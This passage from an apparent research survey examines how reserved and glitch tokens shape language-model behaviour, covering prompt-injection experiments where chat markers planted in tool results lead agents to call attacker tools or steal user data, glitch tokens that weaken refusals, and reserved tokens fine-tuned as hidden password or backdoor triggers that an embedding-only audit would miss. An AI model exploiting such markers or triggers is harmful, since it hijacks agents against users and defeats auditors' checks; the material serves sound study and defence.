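Another intervention targets the embedding directly. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, introduced GlitchEdit, which changes the problem token's embedding without further training. As *GlitchPatch* describes the method, it mixes the token's vector with those of normal neighbours. The *GlitchPatch* experiments compared all four repairs on the same ten models, counting a token as repaired only if it passed repetition, spelling and length:

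| Method | What it changes | Average share repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations of selected late MLP neurons | 24.63% |
| GlitchEdit | The token's embedding | 58.39% |
| GlitchCleaner | Late MLP layers, through trained additions | 70.73% |
| GlitchPatch | The input IDs | 85.10% |

GlitchProber's repair rate is about half the figure in its original paper. It repaired only 22.9% of the tokens that failed repetition, so the harder tasks do not explain the difference. Most of the models are newer, and the team that ran the comparison had designed two of the other methods, so an independent test would be useful.

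GlitchCleaner, which works on late layers, repairs more tokens than GlitchEdit, which works on the embedding. But GlitchCleaner is also trained on the correct answers, so this difference does not show where the fault lies. The evidence that the problem begins with the token comes from GlitchPatch, which changed only the token.

That experiment does not cover reserved tokens. GlitchPatch leaves control tokens in place because spelling out a control token's name in subwords does not produce an equivalent input.

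## Why a trained control token changes how text is read

A model might respond to a control token such as Qwen's im_start because its written form looks like the kind of string that separates turns in a chat log, or because of the input embedding that its reserved ID selects. An undocumented token with a numbered placeholder name should have little influence if the model responds to the written form, because the name suggests no function. But it could still act as a turn marker if the model responds to the embedding.

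Most experiments on chat templates change the text and the token IDs together, so they can't separate the effects of the two. Zhan and colleagues cite a test by Chang, Jun and Lee (2026), who rewrote Qwen3's template in look-alike Unicode characters. Agents then followed a planted instruction in 17.5% of cases, down from 54.8%. The rewrite removed the reserved IDs but also changed the text, so either change could explain the drop.

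### One text in two encodings

Zhan and colleagues kept the text fixed and changed only the token IDs. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents (models that call external tools on a user's behalf). Each case has a user's request and a simulated tool result in which a third party has planted an instruction. The attack succeeds if the model's next output calls the tool named in that instruction. In "direct harm" cases the call does something damaging, and in "data stealing" cases it sends the user's data elsewhere.

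The planted text includes chat markers. In one version of each prompt, the markers keep their reserved IDs, and in another they are encoded as ordinary subwords, as in the earlier im_start example. The researchers checked in every case that both versions decode to identical bytes and that the planted text in the subword version contains no reserved IDs.

Turning markers into subwords lengthens the prompt, by 7 or 8 tokens in GLM-4.5 and by 31 to 33 in Llama-3.1. An unusual token sequence can change a model's behaviour on its own, so the experiment needed a control. In a third version, the markers keep their reserved IDs, and the researchers split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the token count equals that of the subword version. The effect of the reserved IDs is then

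gap = S(reserved IDs, extra tokens elsewhere) − S(subwords)

where S is the percentage of cases in which the attack succeeds.

Zhan and colleagues tested each of four models on 400 cases of each attack type, in three to five runs. The models always chose their most probable token, but results still varied because the serving software groups requests differently each time, which changes the rounding. Between 0.8% and 23.7% of individual outcomes flipped between identical runs, so they accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run.

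The test compares the two versions of each case. If b cases succeed only with reserved IDs and c cases succeed only with subwords, the difference in success rate across n cases is (b − c)/n. If the encoding made no difference, each of the b + c cases would be equally likely to succeed with either version. For Llama-3.1 on direct harm, b exceeded c by about 233 out of 400 cases.

### What the reserved IDs add

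The table gives success rates in percent and the gap in percentage points. In the last column, plain words such as role names replace the markers.

| Model | Attack type | Reserved IDs, extra tokens elsewhere | Subwords | Gap | Plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 97.8 | 39.7 | 58.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 99.2 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 53.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 71.1 | 11.1 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
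| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 92.7 | 27.2 | 65.5 | 8.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 84.8 | 26.2 | 58.6 | 31.1 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 78.6 | 39.3 | 39.3 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 83.4 | 75.3 | 8.1 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 90.0 | 89.5 | 0.5 | 41.6 |

In three of the four models, removing the reserved IDs lowered success by 39 to 66 points, even though the characters stayed the same. In the control, the extra tokens alone changed success by no more than 1.7 points.

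Zhan and colleagues repeated the test with the extra tokens directly before or after the marker, because splitting words far from the marker might be less disruptive than splitting the marker itself. Placing them before it changed the gap by at most 1.4 points. Placing them after it reduced Llama-3.1's direct-harm gap from 58 to 44 points and made much less difference in GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B. Some of the Llama effect may therefore come from disturbing the text around the boundary, but most of it remains. The Llama-3.1 result was 55.0 points in a different program and 55.2 on the same cases in the usual one.

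The gap was smaller in AgentDojo, a benchmark that runs whole tasks and counts an attack only if it achieves its goal. On a set of 409 task pairs, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. For Llama-3.1 on banking tasks, success fell from 19.1% in the control to 6.7% with subwords, a drop of 12.4 points that eliminated about two thirds of the successful attacks. The gap in points therefore depends heavily on how often the attack works in the control.

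### Why Qwen3-8B seems different

Qwen3-8B followed planted instructions far more often with subword markers than with plain words, so it evidently recognised the markers' text. To measure how much the exact spelling mattered, Zhan and colleagues changed the case of one letter in each subword marker, which left the number of tokens unchanged. Direct-harm success fell by 39 points in Qwen3-8B and changed by less than 10 points in the other models.

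Llama-3.1 showed the opposite pattern. Subword markers worked less well than plain words, and a deliberately wrong marker performed between the two. In that model, it was apparently a slight disadvantage for text to look like a real marker without having its ID.

Qwen3-8B writes a reasoning passage before it acts, which explained much of why its direct-harm gap was small. Turning reasoning off widened the gap from 8.1 to 49.8 points. Success with reserved IDs rose slightly, while success with subwords fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. In a separate run that compared both settings, the share of subword replies that called no tool rose from 25% with reasoning on to 64% with it off.

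Qwen3-8B can therefore detect an apparent new turn from the text, but often only with reasoning on. With the reserved ID, it follows the instruction whether reasoning is on or off. Turning reasoning off also widened the gap between the reserved ID and the subword version in Qwen3-32B, from 17.6 to 34.7 points. In GLM-4.5 the gap hardly changed, because the subword version rarely succeeded even with reasoning on.

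Zhan and colleagues propose that because the reserved markers appear only at real turn boundaries during post-training, their vectors can come to signal that a new turn with instructions has begun. Subwords don't carry that signal because they appear in all kinds of text. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers did not vary the training data to test it.

### Replacing the vector and keeping everything else

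In another experiment, Zhan and colleagues kept the token sequence unchanged and replaced only the input vector at each marker position. They ran all 510 direct-harm cases on two models. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Vector at the marker positions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own reserved vector | 98.2 | 84.1 |
| Another reserved token's vector | 96.1 | 86.9 |
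| The nearest ordinary token's vector | 98.4 | 78.2 |
| The mean of the marker's subword vectors | 58.4 | 76.9 |
| No replacement, marker encoded as subwords | 39.8 | 78.2 |

In Llama-3.1, the mean of the subword vectors recovered only about a third of the difference between subwords and the reserved vector. The vector of a different reserved token, python_tag, recovered nearly all of it, although python_tag normally marks calls to built-in tools and doesn't open a turn. In Qwen3-8B, the replacement vector came from endoftext, which marks the end of a document and is also used as padding.

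In Llama-3.1, the ordinary token vector closest to the marker's own worked just as well, so a token doesn't have to be special to produce the effect. In Qwen3-8B, the closest ordinary vector did no better than subwords, perhaps because it wasn't very close. Zhan and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between im_start and every ordinary token in that model, and the highest was 0.070, so even the closest vector was almost at a right angle to im_start's.

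Closeness is only a partial explanation, however. The same marker text can be split into subwords in many ways, and the researchers compared the split whose average vector was closest to the reserved token's with the one farthest away. The closer split was 12 to 17 points more successful in the two Qwen3 models, but no more successful in Llama-3.1.

The swaps suggest that a lesser-known reserved token, if trained, could have much of a turn marker's influence even if its official purpose is different. A model may respond to something that its control tokens' vectors have in common, which neither the token's name nor its documentation would reveal. An auditor can therefore test such a token by putting it at a turn boundary.

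But the experiment did not include an undocumented or untrained token. The researchers used vector length to choose two replacement tokens with trained embeddings, and both are in active use. An untrained placeholder may have a near-zero or random vector, so it could behave quite differently. The test also used only one replacement reserved token per model and left the rest of the planted text in place, so the model still had other signs that a turn was starting.

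The swaps show that one vector is enough to restore the effect, but not how specific that vector has to be. A useful control would be to swap in the vector of a distant ordinary word or an untrained placeholder. If either worked as well as python_tag, Llama-3.1 might be responding to any unfamiliar vector at that point in the template.

### The effect of instruction tuning

If models learn the signal during fine-tuning, a base model should respond less to the reserved marker than its fine-tuned version. Comparing their tool calls directly is difficult because base models don't reliably end a turn. Zhan and colleagues instead gave both versions the same prompt, followed by the opening of a tool call, and read the scores for the next token. They subtracted the score of the user's intended tool from that of the attacker's tool:

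m = score(attacker's tool) − score(user's tool)

These are the scores before conversion to probabilities, so an increase of 1 in m multiplies the odds in favour of the attacker's tool by about 2.7. The table shows how much higher m was with reserved IDs than with subwords across 200 cases, again with equal token counts.

| Model pair | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
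| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 | +7.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 | +1.14 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 | +2.92 |

In all three pairs, instruction tuning moved the model towards the reserved marker. None of the base models clearly favoured it, and two favoured the subword version. The effect of the extra tokens did not change significantly in any pair, so a general change in how the models handle unusual tokenization probably did not cause the shift.

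The size of these scores is a poor guide to how often an attack succeeds. Seed-OSS-36B has the smallest score after tuning, but its gap in actual tool calls was about 59 points on direct harm. One possible reason is that the researchers used Qwen3's tool-call opening for every model, including Seed-OSS, which has a different format.

The comparison also doesn't show whether instruction tuning changed the marker's vector, the way later layers respond to that vector, or both. Putting the base model's vector for the marker into the tuned model would help separate these possibilities. The pairs did not include Llama-3.1 or GLM-4.5, which had some of the largest gaps.

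### A null result on the same model

Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already compared reserved and split markers on Qwen3-8B and found no effect. According to Zhan and colleagues, splitting each marker into single characters in that comparison lowered the probability of the attacker's tool call from 100.00% to 99.99%. Deng and colleagues concluded that the attack relies on tag-like syntax and that reserved tokens play no special role.

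Zhan and colleagues applied the same split to their own cases and counted completed attacks. In the direct-harm cases on Qwen3-8B, attack success fell by 54 points compared with a control of equal length. The usual subword split reduced it by only 8 points. Single characters probably make the marker's text harder for this model to recognise.

Zhan and colleagues then measured the target call's probability, as Deng and colleagues had done, on cases that met the earlier study's selection rules. In Qwen3-8B it fell only from 99.998% to 99.860%, which closely reproduces the null result. In Llama-3.1 it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%. Zhan and colleagues call the Qwen3-8B result a ceiling effect, because the probability was above 99% in every selected case and so could barely reflect a difference between the encodings.

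The figures show a ceiling effect. The combined probability of all the other tools rose seventyfold, from 0.002% to 0.14%, but this increase is barely noticeable when the report gives only the target's probability.

The measure may also have missed the effect because of how Zhan and colleagues reproduced it. They supplied the opening of a tool call and compared only the names of the available tools, so a model that would have answered without calling a tool still had to choose one. In the reasoning test, the subword version usually failed by answering without calling a tool.

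The explanation is convincing for Zhan and colleagues' own data but slightly less certain for Deng and colleagues' original study, which used a different planted text optimised by an automated search. On Qwen3-8B, the gap depends on the wording. When Zhan and colleagues tried two other planted texts, the gap was 18.8 points with one and absent with the other, which succeeded about 94% of the time in every encoding. So Deng and colleagues may have been right that their particular attack didn't need reserved IDs, but their result doesn't show that the IDs have no influence.

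### When the written form is enough

In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) separated the effect of a marker's text from the effect of its token IDs in a simpler setting. They gave five models 296 ordinary tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and planted an instruction in the user's message. The attack succeeded if the model printed a particular string. They tested the same instruction with no marker, with a marker encoded as ordinary text, and with a marker encoded as reserved IDs.

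When the system message described only the task, the marker's appearance raised the average success rate by 30.4 points, from 62.4% to 92.8%, and its ID added only 7.1 more, bringing it to 99.9%. With a differently worded instruction, the appearance added 7.0 points and the ID lowered the rate by 1.2. These results seem at first to contradict the large gaps in Zhan and colleagues' experiment.

The same ceiling explains part of the disagreement. In Llama-3.1, the first instruction succeeded 99.7% of the time with the marker as ordinary text, so using the reserved ID could raise the success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. Yang and colleagues then added a system-message warning telling the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it. The table gives success rates in percent.

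| Model | No warning, ordinary text | No warning, reserved IDs | Warning, ordinary text | Warning, reserved IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.7 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 67.2 | 100.0 | 23.3 | 99.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.0 | 99.7 | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 98.0 | 100.0 | 41.2 | 45.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 |

With the warning in place, the reserved IDs raised attack success by 48 points in Llama-3.1 and 76 in Ministral. The Llama figure is close to the 50 to 58 points that Zhan and colleagues found, although the tasks and the position of the planted text differed. The IDs made little difference in the other three models. The warning stopped nearly all attacks on Gemma, while gpt-oss-20b followed the planted instruction almost regardless of how it was presented.

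Yang and colleagues did not equalise the number of tokens, but the other team's controls suggest that this matters little. Ceiling effects can't explain all the variation either. With the warning, Qwen3.8-27B's success rate had plenty of room to rise, yet the reserved IDs added less than 5 points when the planted text imitated a user's turn. When the text imitated a tool result, they raised success from 0.7% to 53.4%. The influence of a reserved ID thus depends on which boundary it marks, even within one model.

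A marker's ID changes how the model divides up the text, and a reserved ID can also make a planted instruction less effective. When the text imitated a system message and there was no warning, Llama-3.1 followed the planted instruction 90.9% of the time with markers written as ordinary text and 25.7% with reserved IDs. The averages over the five models were 68.0% and 46.9%.

### The case for writing style

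Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models infer who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds. Their evidence comes from inside the model. They took passages of neutral web text and put identical copies inside the markers for each role, such as user, tool output or the model's own reasoning. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell from a token's hidden state h which markers surrounded it:

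P(role r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

Here the probe learns the numbers w_r and b_r for each role. The copies contain the same words, so the probe can succeed only by detecting how the markers affect the hidden states of the text between them. It was highly accurate on passages it had not seen. Control tokens therefore clearly change how the model represents text when the text itself gives no clue to the speaker.

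When style and markers conflicted, however, the probe's scores followed style. In a conversation about gardening, the probe gave gpt-oss-20b's reasoning passages an average score of 85% for the reasoning role. The score was 83% without any role markers and 85% with the whole conversation inside user markers. Ye and colleagues conclude that reasoning-like style and reasoning markers produce the same internal signal, and that style produces more of it.

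They repeated the test with 200 real conversations and four models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. User-written text inside tool markers should have scored close to 0% for the user role, but it scored 76% to 88%. Its score for the tool role never exceeded 20%. The markers did have some effect. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for instance, they raised the tool score from 4.1% to 19.5%.

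The probe scores also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, those in the group with the lowest user scores succeeded 2% of the time, and those in the group with the highest succeeded 70% of the time. The researchers varied these scores with plain statements about who was speaking, without needing a reserved token. This is good evidence that ordinary text can take over a role, but the statements may also have affected the agent in ways that the score doesn't capture.

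Some of what looks like style comes from token IDs. In gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning passage starts directly after a control token, so an opening "The" has no space before it and gets a different ID from "The" in the middle of a sentence. Only the version without the space strongly raised the reasoning score. Ye and colleagues also mention, on the paper's project page, the familiar problem that a hosted service may split a typed role tag into ordinary tokens.

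The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, partly because the experiments measure different things. Ye and colleagues change the markers around a long passage and measure which role the words inside it resemble. Zhan and colleagues keep the words the same and test whether the model acts as though a new turn has started. A model could use a reserved vector to detect the boundary and style to identify who is speaking after it.

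Two further results fit this pattern, because in both the marker did little to establish a particular role. Ye and colleagues found that inserting system markers had no effect on how strongly the following text registered as a system message. When Zhan and colleagues changed the role named in the planted turn from system to user, the gap moved by no more than 3 points in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1. GLM-4.5 was an exception, as the same change reduced its gap by 25 points.

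The choice of models may matter as much as the method. Ye and colleagues' most detailed evidence comes from gpt-oss-20b, in which Yang and colleagues found almost no benefit from reserved IDs in a planted user turn. Qwen3, the only family in both the probe experiments and Zhan and colleagues' main test, had the smallest gap in that test. Ye and colleagues did not publish probe results for Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 or Seed-OSS-36B, the models most sensitive to the reserved vector. Running the probes on those models, with the same text in both encodings, would show whether a reserved ID changes the role the model assigns to the words after it or affects the model's behaviour in some other way.

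## Special tokens and refusal behaviour

Several experiments show how trained control tokens can change whether a model refuses a harmful request. Security research, including *Mind the Inconspicuous* (Yu, Luo et al., 2025), also reports that special tokens in a user's input can weaken refusals. The evidence is weaker for poorly trained tokens, and there appears to be no controlled test of a reserved token whose function is unexplained.

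A model that doesn't refuse may have misread the request or produced nonsense rather than complied. Some studies detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so they count nonsense as a lost refusal. In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Liu and Wu (2026) studied how tokenization can remove refusals in five model families. They found that only 48% of the lost refusals led to harmful output, ranging from 29% to 65% across the models. A useful test therefore needs at least three outcomes: a refusal, a harmful answer and anything else.

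### Bringing back a refusal in the middle of an answer

Chat models mostly learn to refuse at the start of a reply, and they tend to continue a harmful answer once it is under way. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) measured this by starting models partway through harmful answers that another model had written. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, 25 tokens of such an answer reduced refusals from nearly 100% to below 10%.

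The researchers found that they could restore the refusal with the assistant header, the short sequence in a chat template that ends the user's turn and opens the assistant's. They call the tokens in this header "safety tokens" because the model's hidden states at those positions indicate whether the text so far is harmful. Despite the name, they are ordinary parts of the template that no developer added for safety.

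The first version of the method needs no training. At intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation, adds the header and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If the model starts to refuse, the software stops the original answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the answer continues.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time when 100 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place. Reinserting the header raised its refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 tokens. Most of the well-aligned open models also exceeded 95%, but the method worked less well on a small DeepSeek reasoning model. The other models came from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and gpt-oss families.

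The second version reads the model's hidden state at one token of the reinserted header, without generating any text. A probe, the same kind of linear classifier that Ye and colleagues used to detect roles, uses this state to estimate whether the answer is harmful. If the probe classifies the answer as harmful, the software stops it. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe for each model on about 30,000 conversations, which they sampled every 25 tokens. The probes were more than 99.5% accurate on conversations held back from training. Probes that read the hidden state at the answer's latest token were consistently worse.

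The table gives results for Gemma-2-9b, in percent. The ranges cover four sets of harmful requests, with each request followed by 500 prefilled tokens of a harmful answer. XSTest contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

| Method | Harmful answers refused or stopped | Harmless XSTest prompts refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.0–1.3 | 14.0 |
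| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 95.0–99.2 | 20.6 |
| Reinserting the header | 79.2–93.6 | 6.2 |
| Probe on the header | 99.7–100.0 | 0.4 |

In the last column, 14.0% is the model's own refusal rate. The other figures count prompts that a check flagged during normal generation, so the checks don't make the model less cautious. On seven ordinary benchmarks, including maths, coding and general knowledge, reinserting the header flagged at most 0.6% of harmless prompts, and the probe flagged at most 1.8%. The probe takes about 25 milliseconds per check, however long the answer is.

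A plain question about harm stopped more harmful answers than the header did, but it also flagged over three times as many harmless prompts. Both control tokens and ordinary words can therefore interrupt a harmful answer.

The experiment also does not show that the reserved IDs are responsible. In Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the probe reads the role name, "assistant" or "model", which is an ordinary word. In gpt-oss-120b, it reads the control token that opens the message content. On Llama-3.1-8B, the header's control tokens and the word "assistant" alone both gave a much clearer signal than a line break. Adding an unused reserved token to that comparison would show how much of the signal depends on the header's training. The experiment that encoded the same text in two ways isolated the effect of reserved IDs, but it tested planted tool instructions, and nobody seems to have repeated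 it on refusals.

The most likely explanation is that the header returns the model to the point where it learned to refuse. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on refusals ties the model's judgement of harm to the header tokens. They also found that, on one harmful prompt, internal features of Gemma 2 linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout the answer and became active at the reinserted header. The tool that identified these features came from the base version of the model, so this is supporting evidence at best.

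The probe's near-perfect scores also warrant some caution. All the harmful training examples came from a GPT model that the researchers had deliberately misaligned, and the same model wrote the harmful openings used in the tests, so the probe may have learned partly to recognise that model's style. Style can't be the whole explanation, because the probe also worked when an attack caused the tested model to write the harmful answer itself. On Gemma-2-9b, it reduced the average success rate of four such attacks from over 50% to 2%. But the researchers counted an attack as stopped whenever a check flagged the reply, whether or not the reply was harmful.

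### Tokens trained to mark refusals

A developer can also use a special token to mark refusals. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) added two tokens to Llama-3 8B, one for refusing and one for responding. Every example answer used in fine-tuning began with one of them, so the model learned to generate a token first and then a matching reply.

Because the model gives the refusal token a probability, a developer can adjust the refusal rate without further training. For a prompt x, the software starts the reply with the refusal token if

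p(refuse | x) > T

where T is a threshold between 0 and 1. Lowering T makes the model refuse more often. Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,000 requests that a model should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Only one of the five categories of refusal concerned safety. The others included questions with missing information and requests that the model lacks the means to fulfil. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

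| Type of request | Normal sampling | Threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Treats the model as a person | 87.8 | 93.8 |
| Incomplete | 90.7 | 95.0 |
| Indeterminate | 85.8 | 88.5 |
| Unsupported | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| Similar requests that the model should answer | 13.3 | 22.8 |

The lower threshold increased refusals in every category, but it also raised the share of wrongly refused requests from 13.3% to 22.8%. Refusals of safety requests had almost no room to increase, because a version of the model without the tokens already refused 99.2% of these requests.

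Separate refusal tokens for the five categories gave finer control. Preventing the model from producing one category's token reduced refusals in that category and changed the others little. The exception was requests that treat the model as a person, such as questions about its opinions. Many of these also fit another category, so the model could refuse them with that category's token.

The token influences the reply but doesn't fully determine it. In ordinary use, the model refused in 97% of the replies that began with the refusal token and answered in 86% of those that began with the response token. These percentages alone don't prove that the token has an effect, since the request influences both the token and the reply. The threshold and suppression tests are better evidence because the researchers changed the choice of token while keeping the request the same.

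A later test suggests that training matters more than the kind of token. *A2D* (2025) describes a method for training diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a reply in any order, to output a refusal marker in place of harmful text. It compares four markers: a reserved token that had never appeared in the training data, the common word "the", the rarer word "claim" and the existing end-of-sequence token. All four gave similar protection. The method uses the end-of-sequence token because it did the least damage to the model's general abilities.

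A previously untrained placeholder can therefore acquire a role in refusals without any change to its name, but so can the word "the".

### Where the claim about untrained tokens comes from

Papers on glitch tokens often mention that these tokens can weaken a model's guardrails, the training and filters that prevent harmful output. Several cite *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024), in which Geiping, Shu and colleagues used an automated search to find strings that made Llama 2 chat models produce a chosen output. Some of these strings contained glitch tokens.

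Many of the chosen outputs had little to do with harmful requests. They included swear words, a false statement, a promise of a refund and a reply that never ended. Geiping and colleagues measured success by how closely the output matched the target text. Finding glitch tokens in a successful string doesn't show what they contributed, because the search keeps any token that brings the output closer to the target. A token with an unusual vector could be useful without affecting refusals in particular. The search also succeeded when the researchers restricted it to Chinese characters or to symbols.

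Later papers repeated the claim, sometimes more strongly. Land and Bartolo wrote that under-trained tokens "can potentially be exploited" to get around guardrails, and cited Geiping and colleagues. Their own experiments measured how likely models were to output the tokens, not whether the tokens affected refusals. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) cited the same source for the stronger claim that these tokens "have been shown to expose larger attack surfaces". Yet it also reported that many of the tokens that weakened refusals in its own tests were very common in training data.

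Tang and colleagues provide more direct evidence in the paper that introduced GlitchEdit. They report that glitch tokens can bypass safety mechanisms in many models, with an average unsafe-output rate of 96.36% that fell to 2.87% after they edited the tokens' embeddings. These figures compare tokens before and after repair, so they don't show how often the models would have given unsafe answers without any glitch token.

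In a later, cleaner comparison, Tang and colleagues wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, each request with a randomly chosen glitch token. They then used GlitchPatch to encode the same text with token IDs that cause fewer problems, where a replacement was available. Another language model judged whether the replies were unsafe. The table gives the percentage of replies judged unsafe.

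| Model | Original token IDs | Replacement IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.3 | 4.1 |
| Average | 23.4 | 6.1 |

This is good evidence that a token's ID can affect safety, since the characters and the model's weights stayed the same. The judge checked for unsafe content, so nonsense should not have counted as compliance. It agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled replies, and a few random errors can't explain a 17-point drop.

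However, the comparison doesn't include the same requests without the added token, so the increase over normal behaviour is unknown. The experiment also needs a control that re-encodes an ordinary word, because unusual tokenization can itself affect refusals.

The larger problem is that few of these glitch tokens are likely to be untrained. Tang and colleagues also count tokens whose spelling or length a model gets wrong, so their sample probably included many that the models had seen often. The experiment is evidence that glitch tokens can make unsafe answers more common, but it doesn't establish this for tokens that never appeared in training, let alone for unused placeholders.

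### How to test a reserved token of unknown function

*A2D* is the closest published comparison, but it trained the reserved token to mark refusals before testing it. A controlled test of an undocumented token would start with a finished model and measure whether adding the token alone changes its refusals.

XSTest would be suitable because it has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones in similar language. The researcher would insert one reserved ID at a time directly into the token sequence, always at the same position, and keep everything else fixed. Since a model may respond to a token only at a turn boundary, the researcher should then repeat the test with each ID placed there.

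A difference from the unmodified prompts would not be enough, because any added token might change the reply. The test needs four comparisons:

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The same prompts with nothing added, run several times | How much do results vary by chance? |
| A random vector of the same length as the token's embedding | Does any unfamiliar vector have this effect? |
| Ordinary tokens | Does any added token have this effect? |
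| A control token known to affect refusals | Can the test detect a real effect? |

Repeated runs matter because identical runs can give different outcomes, as they did in the experiments of Zhan and colleagues.

Ordinary tokens are an essential control because they can also have very large effects. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that Olmo-3-7B, a base model, gave harmful responses to 42.4% of unsafe requests when researchers started its replies with one short opening, and to 0.2% when they used another. Both openings contained the word "Okay" and differed only in what came before it. By comparison, a reserved token that changed refusals by a few percentage points would be unremarkable.

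The ordinary tokens should also resemble the reserved ones as closely as possible. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), a study of where refusals arise inside a model, offers a precedent. It used 16 control sets of the same size for each set of words linked to refusing or complying. Eight contained random non-special tokens, and the other eight contained tokens whose output embeddings were similar in length to those of the original words. For a reserved token that the model only reads, the researcher would match the length of the input embedding instead.

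Testing many tokens makes false positives likely. In gpt-oss-20b, with 1,081 numbered placeholders, the usual significance level of 5% would flag about 54 tokens even if none had any effect. A simple correction divides the level by the number of tests:

0.05 / 1,081 ≈ 0.000046

Suppose a token turns b refusals into other replies and causes no changes in the opposite direction. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the probability of a result at least this one-sided would be

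2 × (1/2)^b

This is about 0.000031 with b = 16, which is below the corrected level, but about 0.000061 with b = 15, which is above it. The test could therefore detect a token that removes refusals on 16 of the 200 unsafe prompts (8%), if all the changes go one way. Detecting smaller effects or testing the token at a second position would require more prompts.

The first round would produce about 216,000 replies to unsafe prompts alone, so it makes sense to use it only to find candidates. A second round would test those candidates on new prompts and compare them with the controls. If 20 candidates remained, the corrected significance level would be 0.0025. To reach that level, a candidate would need a larger effect than every control token in a set of at least 399, because the probability of ranking first among 400 by chance is 1/400.

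Finally, people or a language model checked for accuracy would sort the replies into refusals, harmful answers and everything else. If a token reduces refusals but produces mostly nonsense, it probably just disrupts the model's output. A learned effect on refusals is more likely if harmful answers increase while replies to safe prompts remain normal. The token could still have acquired that effect by accident, so the result would not show whether the developer intended it.

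A negative result would apply only to single tokens in the positions and prompts tested. It would not rule out a planted trigger that works only with another token, a specific phrase or a specific kind of task.

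## Tokens trained to carry a hidden function

A developer can give a spare token a function by fine-tuning the model on examples that pair the token with a chosen behaviour. The model then shows the behaviour when the token is in its input and otherwise works much as before. Model owners use such pairings as fingerprints to recognise their own models later. An attacker could use the same technique to plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger.

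A single layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W shows why ordinary use may not reveal the pairing. If e is the token's vector and g is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output, a plain training step on that token changes the matrix by

ΔW = −η g eᵀ

For any input x, the layer's output then changes by

ΔW x = −η (e · x) g

The change is large when x is the token's own vector and close to zero when x is nearly at right angles to it. Training on a rare token therefore has very little effect on how the model handles other inputs if their vectors are unlike the token's, and users almost never type the token. Later layers receive mixtures of many tokens, so the token is less cleanly separated from other inputs there.

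### A reserved token as a password

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used the first of Llama 3.1's numbered placeholders as a password. They trained the model to write poetically only when the prompt both asked for that style and contained the placeholder. In other training examples, the password was wrong or missing and the answer was not poetic. A language model then scored the style of new answers from 0 to 100.

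| Prompt | Poetic-style score |
|---|---|
| Request for poetic style, with the placeholder | 74.4 |
| Same request, no password | 17.3 |
| Same request, with one of nine wrong passwords | 9.3–13.4 |
| Same request, with the placeholder's name in altered letters | 12.8 and 14.9 |
| Ordinary assistant prompt, with the placeholder | 20.0 |

The altered names look like the placeholder but do not contain its ID, and they had no more effect than a wrong password. This small pilot used one training run and 50 questions per condition, and tested a harmless behaviour. In larger tests, the group used an ordinary word fragment, "dziew", as the password for models trained on dangerous advice. When those models received both the request and the password, 50% to 77% of their coherent answers to a separate set of questions were harmful, compared with 2% to 15% without the password.

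In the pilot, the researchers started from a copy of Llama 3.1 in which the placeholder token had a nonzero input embedding. They froze that embedding while training small additions to the model, and the rest of the model learned to respond to it. An auditor who compared only the input embeddings before and after this fine-tuning would find no difference.

### Fingerprints made from unusual text

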